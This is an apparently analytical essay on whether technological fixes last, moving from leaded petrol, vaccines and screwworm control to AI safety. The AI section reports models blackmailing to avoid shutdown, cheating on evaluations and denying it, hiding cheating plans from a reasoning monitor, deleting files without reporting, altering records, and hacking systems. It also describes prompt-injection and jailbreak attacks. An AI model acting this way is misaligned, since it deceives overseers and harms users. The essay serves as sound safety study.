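Tetraethyl lead was a corrective technique, added to petrol to make existing engines work better. In the early 1970s its makers, DuPont and Ethyl, wanted to correct its effects in the same way, by adding a lead trap to each car to catch lead particles in the exhaust. Somebody would have had to dispose of the lead, and a car with a broken trap would have polluted as before. Taking the lead out of petrol made all of that unnecessary.

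Something still had to do lead's job in petrol, however, and the new problems came from the substitutes. Removing something is safest when nothing has to replace it. Otherwise, the new problems depend on the substitute, as with refrigerants. Lead's substitutes were mostly rearranged petrol molecules, which helps to explain why the new problems were fairly small.

Keeping lead out of petrol for cars also takes little enforcement, because leaded petrol ruins catalytic converters, the devices that first created a market for unleaded petrol. A filling station that sold leaded petrol today would damage its customers' cars, whereas secret production of CFC-11 was still profitable years after the ban. Aircraft have no converters, which may be one reason why their leaded fuel has lasted so long.

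In the terms of the earlier model, r changed between the two fixes. The first replaced knock, a limit on engine performance, with the poisoning of hundreds of millions of people, so r was far above 1. For the second, r was far below 1, because the poisoning gave way to some benzene, some polluted wells and a modest cost to refiners. The first fix is evidence against the ecomodernist view that new problems are usually better than old ones, while Ellul's view that each remedy does more harm than the last doesn't fit the second.

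### Who gets the credit?

The best argument for calling this a technological fix starts with drivers, who changed almost nothing. They kept driving the same kind of car and bought a slightly different fuel. Most of the early fall in lead happened as they replaced old cars with ones that had catalytic converters, whether or not they knew about lead poisoning. Refiners already knew how to make octane in other ways, and the EPA put the real cost difference at less than 2 cents a gallon. It is hard to imagine a government banning leaded petrol if the ban had taken most cars off the road.

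The argument against crediting the technology is that it was available for decades while lead stayed in petrol. The American oil company Amoco had sold high-octane unleaded petrol since before the Second World War, but most drivers bought leaded petrol because it was cheaper. Carmakers fitted converters because the Clean Air Act required cleaner exhaust, and refiners installed isomerisation when demand for unleaded octane and limits on lead left them little choice. Countries that could have bought proven equipment from abroad kept using lead until their governments banned it.

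The second argument is stronger. It explains the timing, since lead declined when the law changed, not when someone invented a substitute. The San Diego airport also shows that a better fuel can be on sale and still fail to replace leaded fuel. But the first argument explains why the law succeeded. In aviation, where the substitutes are less convenient, Congress has been much more cautious, and pilots still lack a substitute that is sold everywhere.

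Regulation was therefore decisive, and technology made it affordable. Weinberg hoped inventions would let societies avoid such political decisions. With lead, they made the decision easier, but governments still had to make it, against an industry that had denied the harm for forty years. Ellul would call the permits, inspectors and catalysts technique too, but they removed a poison from the air that almost everyone breathed.

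## Why some fixes last and others must be renewed

American children still get a measles vaccine that came into use in 1968, but doctors have had to keep replacing antibiotics since the 1940s. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (2017), the biologists Kennedy and Read try to explain the difference. Their comparison has fewer confounding differences than most in this field, because drugs and vaccines are both used to control the same kinds of pathogens.

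Six years after penicillin was introduced, most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals were resistant to it, whereas most human vaccines have kept working for decades. Whether the pathogen is a bacterium or a virus doesn't fully explain this difference, because influenza and herpes viruses became resistant to new drugs within a few years, while several species of bacteria have never evolved resistance to the vaccines against them.

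One might expect vaccines to fail sooner than antibiotics. Joice and Lipsitch (2013), in *Targeting Imperfect Vaccines against Drug-Resistance Determinants*, point out that a strain with even a modest advantage in vaccinated people can do very well where nearly everyone is vaccinated. By contrast, only a small share of people take a given antibiotic at any one time.

### Acting early and on many targets

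An infection usually starts with a few microbes, which multiply for hours or days before the person feels ill. Most patients take a drug only then, when there may be billions of microbes and a few already carry a mutation that protects them. The drug kills the others and leaves these few to multiply. A vaccine prepares the immune system in advance, so the microbes never become that numerous. In monkeys, measles vaccination cut the amount of virus at least a thousandfold.

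Acting early also makes it harder for resistance to spread. A patient who starts treatment late is already infectious, so a mutant that survives a day longer than the rest has an extra day to infect someone else. In a vaccinated person, a slightly hardier mutant will probably never become numerous enough to infect anyone else.

The second difference is the number of targets. A drug often blocks a single step in a microbe's chemistry, while a vaccine prompts the body to recognise many places on the microbe. After a tetanus booster, a person has about 100 different antibodies against the toxin. The set differs from person to person, so a mutant that got past one person's defences would face different ones in the next person.

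The best evidence for this second explanation comes from laboratory tests with single antibodies. Measles and polio viruses can mutate to escape one antibody, but neither has escaped its vaccine, so something about facing many antibodies at once must stop them.

### What a second target does to the odds

Suppose an infection has reached a billion bacteria when treatment starts, and each has a one in 100 million chance of carrying a mutation that defeats a certain drug. These numbers are only assumptions. The expected number of resistant bacteria is

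10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10

so the drug will almost certainly leave survivors. Now add a second drug with a different target and the same odds. If the two mutations are independent, the chance that one bacterium has both is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁶, and the expected number is

10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻⁷

which means that about one patient in ten million has a bacterium that can survive both drugs. The table adds what happens if treatment starts when there are only a thousand bacteria.

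| Bacteria when treatment starts | Expected resistant bacteria, one target | Expected resistant bacteria, two independent targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |

Across a million patients, late treatment with one drug would leave about ten million resistant bacteria, while early treatment with the same drug would leave about ten. With both advantages, there would almost certainly be none. Kennedy and Read reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which the two advantages together have a much stronger effect than either alone.

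This assumes that resistance to each drug arises independently. Suppose instead that one bacterium in a billion has a mutation that defeats both drugs, perhaps by pumping them out of the cell. The expected number of survivors is then 1 instead of one ten-millionth, and adding a third drug that the same pump removes would not lower that number.

Bacteria can also acquire several kinds of resistance at once by picking up genes from other bacteria. *Changing Priorities in Vaccinology* (Tagliabue and Rappuoli, 2018) reports that researchers in Japan isolated a dysentery bacterium resistant to four drugs as early as 1956.

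Doctors can also lose the advantage of combining drugs if they give them one after the other. If ten bacteria survive the first drug, they can grow back to a billion, and about ten of those will resist the second. This is why doctors treat HIV and tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

### The vaccines that failed

If this explanation is right, the vaccines that microbes have escaped should be the ones that act too late or on too few targets. Kennedy and Read find this in each well-documented case.

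Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, are the clearest example of a fix that must be renewed. They kept the birds healthy but did not stop the virus from multiplying and spreading to others, so it had many chances to mutate and overcame two generations of vaccine. In an experiment published in 2015, Read and colleagues found that the deadliest strains killed unvaccinated chickens too quickly to spread far, whereas vaccinated birds survived and shed the virus for weeks. The vaccines may therefore have helped deadlier strains to survive. If so, they created a successor problem, although farmers can protect their own birds by vaccinating them.

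Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, escaped in another way. It comes in more than ninety types, each with a different sugar coat, and the vaccine PCV7 covered seven of them. Some of the other types became more common, and one of the seven evaded all the antibodies against its old coat through a single exchange of genes, which gave it the coat of an uncovered type.

Kennedy and Read count only the exchange of coats as resistance, because the vaccine still worked against the types it was designed for. That definition is reasonable, but a child who catches pneumonia from a different type is just as ill. In a later article, *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (2020), they add a third requirement, that a vaccine should protect against all the types in circulation. PCV13, which targets thirteen types, has replaced PCV7.

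Other vaccines target too few parts of the pathogen. Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one region of the virus nine amino acids long, and any of several single mutations can disguise it. The newer whooping cough vaccines contain only a few of the bacterium's proteins, and strains without one of those proteins have spread in several countries. Manufacturers switched to them because the older vaccine, made from whole bacteria, caused more fevers and sore arms, but the switch made the vaccine easier to evade.

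These exceptions fit the explanation well, but failures are easy to explain afterwards, so a warning given in advance is better evidence. In November 2020, a month before mass vaccination against Covid began in Britain and the United States, the biologists Kennedy and Read pointed out that many candidate vaccines targeted the same protein, the spike, so a virus that escaped one might escape others. A year later the Omicron variant, with dozens of changes to its spike, infected large numbers of vaccinated people, and manufacturers have updated their vaccines several times since. This only partly confirms the explanation, because Kennedy and Read had called for tests but had not predicted failure, and immunity from earlier infections would also have favoured a changed virus.

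### Renewal is not failure

A fix can still be worth having after it starts to wear out. Kennedy and Read note that in every case they compared, the drug or vaccine kept benefiting public health substantially after resistance first appeared. The hepatitis B vaccine still prevents disease despite the mutants. In the United States, serious pneumococcal disease in young children fell by roughly 90 percent between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s, even though PCV7 had to be replaced during that time.

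Tagliabue and Rappuoli explain that antibiotics must be continually replaced because each new one favours the bacteria that will eventually make it useless. Researchers kept up until the 1970s, but have since found it very hard to discover new classes. In 2022 Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated that resistance had directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

That toll is terrible, but most of it comes from infections that killed a much larger share of people before antibiotics existed. The need to keep replacing drugs is a reason to worry about the supply of new ones, but it doesn't mean that introducing penicillin was a mistake.

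Tagliabue and Rappuoli recommend using vaccines to prevent more infections, so that doctors need fewer antibiotics and the drugs stay effective longer. Their paper lists the vaccine manufacturer GSK as an affiliation, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but they acknowledge that a vaccine takes at least a week to work and that only an antibiotic can save someone who already has a severe bacterial infection. Joice and Lipsitch suggest that vaccines also target the proteins that make bacteria resistant. Resistance would then be a disadvantage to bacteria in vaccinated people.

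### Sterile flies against the screwworm

Some fixes keep working unchanged, but only if people do enough of them. The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its maggots eat the living flesh and can kill a cow. The female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, saw that people could breed huge numbers of the flies in factories, sterilise them with radiation and release them from planes.

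Knipling worked out the effect with a simple model. Suppose the wild population grows fivefold each generation if left alone, and females choose mates at random. With N wild males and S sterile ones, a fraction N/(N + S) of matings are fertile, so the next generation contains

5N × N/(N + S)

wild males. The population shrinks only if S is more than four times N. The table starts with a million wild males and compares two programmes, each of which releases the same number of sterile males in every generation.

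| Generation | Wild males, 9 million sterile | Wild males, 3 million sterile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

With nine million sterile males, the method becomes more effective over time because fewer and fewer wild males are left to compete with them. Releasing only three million gives less than a third of the benefit. It may slow the outbreak a little, but the outbreak still grows and the method becomes less effective with each release.

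The American campaign released about 500 million sterile flies a week and, by the usual account, eradicated the screwworm from the United States in 1966. But the fly was still common in Mexico and kept coming back. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports that confirmed American cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972. In 1976 Guy Bush and colleagues suggested that years of breeding in factories had produced males that competed badly in the wild. Others blamed the weather and careless ranchers.

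The United States and its neighbours then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to the Darién, the jungle between Panama and Colombia. The land is narrow there, so a much smaller programme could keep the fly from spreading back north. Before the barrier failed, the US-Panamanian commission that ran it was producing 20 million sterile flies a week, 4 percent of the number in the 1960s campaign. This upkeep was cheap, but it had to continue indefinitely because the fly still lived in South America.

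### How the barrier failed

In late February 2023, officials in Darién province faced about 800 cases, according to Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026). The commission decided to increase production to 100 million flies a week but did not reach that level until November 2024, the same month Mexico confirmed its first cases. The large factories of the earlier campaign had closed long before. David Taylor, who had worked on the programme for the USDA, attributed the closures to overconfidence. Reuters also blames changes of government, late funding, bureaucracy and tension between the United States and Mexico. These problems explain why the response was slow, but it is less clear why the barrier broke after holding for so long.

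By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 screwworm cases in animals and 2,850 in people (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). The fly had reached the United States in June, when officials found it in a three-week-old calf about 50 miles from the Mexican border (Hanna and Bynum, 2026, *What to know about the New World screwworm fly*).

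At first the American outbreak seemed to be fading. There were only four new cases in August, and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, presented the low numbers as a success. But there were more than 100 in November, as Charles (2026) reports in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*. By 4 December the total was 218, 163 of them in Texas, according to Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas, Raising Concerns for Ranchers* (2026). That is still a tiny fraction of the number of cases in 1972.

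A shortage of sterile flies is hampering the response (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). Mexico and Panama produce about 150 million a week, less than a third of what experts recommend. A factory in Texas should open in April 2027, and APHIS announced 228 jobs there in November 2026 (*USDA Begins Hiring for Nation’s Largest Facility to Combat New World Screwworm*). The factory should eventually add 300 million flies a week, which would bring the total to 450 million, still slightly below the 1960s figure.

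The contract to build the factory is for $610 million, and an adviser to Rollins said that finishing it sooner would cost another $250 million. By one estimate, the fly could cause $2.5 billion in damage in the American Southwest alone. A spare factory would probably seem well worth the money now, though it would have seemed wasteful for decades.

The screwworm programme was a bounded success for about half a century, and it failed for lack of upkeep rather than because it created a worse problem. Its success made the upkeep harder to defend, because few ranchers working today had ever seen a screwworm, just as few parents have seen polio.

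### Five conditions for a lasting fix

These cases suggest five conditions that might help a fix last: the target doesn't adapt, people can measure the result, only a few producers have to change, an affordable substitute exists, and the work can eventually stop.

| | Smallpox | CFCs | Lead in car petrol | Screwworm | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target doesn't adapt | Yes, in practice | Yes, but producers can cheat | Yes, but producers can resist | Yes, so far | Usually no |
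| Measurable result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few producers | Doesn't apply | Yes | Few additive makers, many refiners | Doesn't apply | Few makers, countless users |
| Affordable substitute | Doesn't apply | Yes, after some years | Yes | Doesn't apply | Increasingly rare |
| Work can stop | Almost entirely | Partly | Almost entirely | Not while the fly survives in South America | No |

Lead in car petrol comes closest to meeting all five conditions, although hundreds of refineries had to change. Two of the conditions, the number of producers and the price of a substitute, don't apply to smallpox or the screwworm because they matter only when the harm comes from something people want to make or use. Controlling CFCs has no clear stopping point, since someone has to keep checking the air for banned gases.

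All five cases have measurable results, so measurability can't explain why antibiotics need replacing. It may still be necessary for a fix to last, since without air samples nobody would have noticed the illegal CFC-11. Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules don't separate lasting fixes from ones that must be renewed either, because penicillin arguably passes all three.

Antibiotics differ from the other four mainly because their targets adapt, and this seems to be what forces people to find new fixes. The lack of a stopping point has a milder effect, because people can keep repeating the same fix. For example, the USDA still fights the screwworm with the method it used in the 1950s.

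The target also seems to matter more than the type of fix. Penicillin still works against group A streptococcus, the cause of strep throat, after eighty years. Patients take it after they fall ill, so one would expect resistance based on Kennedy and Read's two mechanisms. For some reason this bacterium has not developed resistance, while *Staphylococcus aureus* did within a few years.

People can also adapt to a fix. A CFC molecule can't evolve, but a foam manufacturer can hide where its gas comes from, and a company that sells a lead additive can bribe officials to keep buying it. The main advantage of having few producers may be that, as with a small population of microbes, there are fewer chances for one to find a way around the fix, and inspectors can watch them all.

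### Too few cases, chosen because they succeeded

Five cases are far too few to establish which conditions matter. Imagine five conditions that have nothing to do with success, each of which holds or fails in each case at random, like the toss of a coin. The chance that a particular condition holds in all four lasting fixes and fails for antibiotics is 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

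1 − (31/32)⁵ ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percent. The real risk of being misled is higher, because anyone who draws up the list after seeing the cases will naturally choose conditions that fit.

The cases are also a biased sample, since smallpox, CFCs and lead are famous because the fixes worked. Kennedy and Read acknowledge a similar problem with vaccines: researchers may have succeeded in making them only against microbes that don't change much, which would make vaccines look more durable than they are. HIV, which changes very fast, still has no vaccine. They reply that the mechanisms they propose might also explain this pattern. That may be true, but then some of the durability they attribute to vaccines would be due to the microbes being easy targets.

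A fairer test would start with every attempt. In the twentieth century, international campaigns tried to eradicate smallpox, hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, polio and Guinea worm. Only one of the seven, the smallpox campaign, has succeeded so far. The polio and Guinea worm campaigns are unfinished, and the other four failed.

The conditions explain some of these failures. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and malaria parasites became resistant to the main drug used against them. Yellow fever survives in monkeys, so vaccination has to continue indefinitely. People treated for hookworm caught it again from soil contaminated with human waste.

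Yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, fits this pattern less well. One injection of penicillin cures it, the bacterium has not become resistant to the drug, and health workers can usually see the sores. Between 1952 and 1964, a campaign by the World Health Organization and UNICEF treated about 50 million people and reduced the disease by around 95 percent. Governments then left the remaining cases to ordinary clinics, many of which had other priorities, and yaws came back.

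## Do fixes for unsafe AI behaviour last?

Unlike a bacterium, which can mutate, an AI model keeps the same parameters, the billions of numbers set in training, until its developer changes them. A fix that works on a model today should therefore work on the same model next year. Unsafe behaviour still returns because people search for ways around the fix, training can reward cheating, and developers keep releasing models with new abilities that the old fix may not cover.

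### Attackers who adapt

Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are models that browse, send email or run programs on their own. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains an AI attacker to find weaknesses in its web browser's agent and tries to patch them before criminals find them. In one demonstration, which eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind.

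OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although Fortune (2025) also quotes the company as optimistic about finding and answering attacks quickly. Anthropic had said much the same a month earlier. It had cut the success rate of attacks on its own browser agent to about 1 percent, but it called this a meaningful risk and said no browser agent was immune.

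Programmers have solved a problem similar to prompt injection. Attackers used to type database commands into website forms, and the databases ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never ran text from a form as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm line between them.

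Many defences work less well than their designers' tests suggest. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Most of the designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested their defences only against attacks that weren't designed to overcome them. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, they beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

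Even a low success rate gives limited protection against a patient attacker. In November 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan held a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded, and the rate was only 0.3 percent for the hardest model to break. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts at that rate is

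1 − 0.997ⁿ

or 26 percent for a hundred attempts and 95 percent for a thousand. Real attempts aren't independent. Only 1,179 contestants ever succeeded, about 133 times each on average, so a skilled attacker would do better than this and most people would do worse.

Developers must keep patching their systems, but each round of fixes seems to make attacks harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Bypassing those for questions about biological weapons took its experts about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

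### Training that rewards cheating

Models learn many of their skills by trial and error. They attempt a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If a trick scores as well as honest work, training strengthens the trick too. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without an attacker.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, adds that most of the five models wouldn't admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that training methods were to blame. This is fairly good news, since developers can change their training methods.

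Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating overall but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheats also shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the test system. Similarly, pneumococcus types not covered by the vaccine became more common. Both fixes were still worthwhile because the total fell substantially in each case.

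Penalising an AI model for planning to cheat can backfire. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the written reasoning of another model in training and penalise any plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model in training learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

Catching most cheats may not be enough, because training can still favour the ones that are missed. Suppose 10 percent of an AI model's attempts are cheats, and each round of training multiplies the ratio of cheats to honest attempts by 1.5 because cheats score better. Suppose a checker then catches nine tenths of the cheats, and training replaces those with honest work. The missed cheats, 1 percent of all attempts, still score better, so their ratio to honest attempts keeps growing by the same factor each round.

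| Rounds of training | Cheating, no checker | Cheating, with checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 6 | 56% | 10% |
| 12 | 94% | 57% |

The checker delays the problem by about six rounds. To stop cheating from growing, the developer has to repair the scoring so that the cheats the checker misses no longer score higher than honest work, which brings the multiplier down to 1 or less. Real training is much messier, but the difference between catching a cheat and removing its reward should still matter.

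Another approach is to limit the damage that cheating does to the rest of a model's behaviour. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive and sabotage elsewhere. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although they cheated as much as before.

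Cheating can also spread between agents that have had no further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could see a record of their teammates' work. The share that cheated was 33 percent when the record was empty and 94 percent after agents saw a teammate's cheat pass. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

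The models themselves had not changed, even though this looks like an infection. A company can remove the effect of the exposure by deleting the shared record and starting new agents. But a third of the agents cheated without any example to copy, and a fresh start would not fix that.

### How often do models cheat?

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, by averaging the share of runs in which they cheat across 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

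Gray Swan has run this cheating test on 20 models. These are some of the rates the tracker showed in early December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
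| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models whose parameters anyone can download scored between 16.6 and 44.1 percent.

With so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so chance may explain part of the gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's, but not the gap between either of them and Grok 4.7. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

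The spread is evidence against the idea that capable models must cheat. The rates also seem to fall between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor in 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 models all cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash models are smaller and cheaper. A single set of results can't show whether the improvement will hold for the next generation of models and tasks.

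Success against cheating doesn't carry over to prompt injection either. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, so that ranking looks quite different from the one for cheating.

### New abilities, old training

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional dilemmas, and some of them, including its own Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributed Claude's behaviour to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, which had been enough while people mainly talked to models but not once models began to take actions.

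When the training didn't cover a situation, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The old fix still worked in chats. It fell short because people had begun to use the models for more than chat, not because the problem had adapted to the fix.

Anthropic has since made good progress on the blackmail tests, but it has also found other failures. In simulated workplaces, models from several developers altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript for a monitoring system and coached a person acting for them. Researchers had started looking for failures in more places, and nothing suggests that the earlier fix caused these ones, so they probably aren't successor problems.

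Knowing about a failure doesn't guarantee a fix. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during security tests, after an outside company's mistake gave them internet access. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models.

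### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce blackmail in the obvious way, by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test for this purpose. The training had surprisingly little effect. They then produced responses in which the model also explained its values, and later tried examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

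| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of them | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the text, although it resembled the test much less. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

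The researchers also ran a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had not improved the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best. A developer who trains on such cases can therefore end up worse informed, because the model passes the test while most of its misbehaviour remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than later models.

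Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training by trial and error. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises also helped slightly, although the model never needed the tools.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, which is training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The models ended up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. This suggests that a model's understanding of the reasons for a behaviour affects what it learns from examples of that behaviour.

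Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, a colleague at Anthropic whose team studies what happens inside the models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the direct training failed to carry over, but they add that some kinds of training carry over better than others. Their evidence is more specific than Lindsey's general judgement, but it comes mainly from small and medium-sized models. They say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. They don't know whether the methods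 will keep working as models become more capable.

Fixing known failures is starting to take less human work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and breaches of privacy. It searched the literature, chose methods and trained models without human help, and it improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. But training on dilemmas similar to those in the target benchmark also raised scores, so a better score alone is weak evidence that a fix addressed the cause.

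### Removing a whole class of failure

Some fixes are meant to make a failure impossible rather than train a model to avoid it. One is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models knew little about that subject but were as capable in others as models trained on unfiltered text. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the filtering still limited what they knew after 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much text.

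Filtering dangerous information out of training data is a lasting fix because it leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to unlock. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, so filtering helps much less when a model is an agent with a search engine. Filters also miss some dangerous material. In a similar experiment at Anthropic in 2025, filtering reduced the model's accuracy above random guessing on questions about weapons by only about a third.

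Filtering removes knowledge that legitimate scientists may need. In 2026, Anthropic described a possible solution, which is to confine such knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. The modules still contain the knowledge, so the developer has to control who can switch them on.

Bad tendencies are harder to filter out of training data than facts. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. This happened only when both models started from the same base model, but it shows that a trait can pass to another model even after a filter removes every visible trace of it.

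One fix in ordinary software has succeeded more completely. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Companies patched them one at a time. Memory-safe languages such as Rust stop most of these mistakes before they do harm, and Google began writing much of its new Android code in them.

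Memory flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. The yearly number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the smaller share doesn't just reflect an increase in other flaws. In 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on one flaw in five million lines of fairly new code, so it may rise as people keep looking, but the difference would still be very large. Rust code can still contain logic errors and mistakes in the sections that programmers exempt from the language's checks.

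Machine-checked proofs go further, because they can show that a program does exactly what its specification requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random programs to several compilers, which translate code into a form that computers can run. They found errors in every compiler, but the errors in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, were all in parts that the proof didn't cover. Proofs like this are difficult to apply to AI because nobody knows how to write a specification such as "doesn't deceive its user" in a form that a computer could check.

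It is easier to prove things about the software around a model than about the model itself. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection in which one model sees only the user's request and plans the work. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't act. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can, for example, refuse to send a private file to an address from a stranger's email. The agent completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test with CaMeL and 84 percent without it.

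CaMeL restores some of the separation between commands and data that protected databases. Hostile text can still distort a summary, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules about where data may go. OpenAI may therefore be right that prompt injection will never be fully solved, but good design can prevent some of its worst consequences without having to block every attack.

### Can a model become resistant?

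The optimists' best argument is that developers have far more control over a model than doctors have over a virus. Developers can copy a model, test it thousands of times before release, look inside it and retrain it. If a fix works, they can replace every copy on their own computers within days, whereas health agencies can't replace the measles virus with a milder one. Developers can also act before release, and Kennedy and Read argue that vaccines have lasted partly because they act early.

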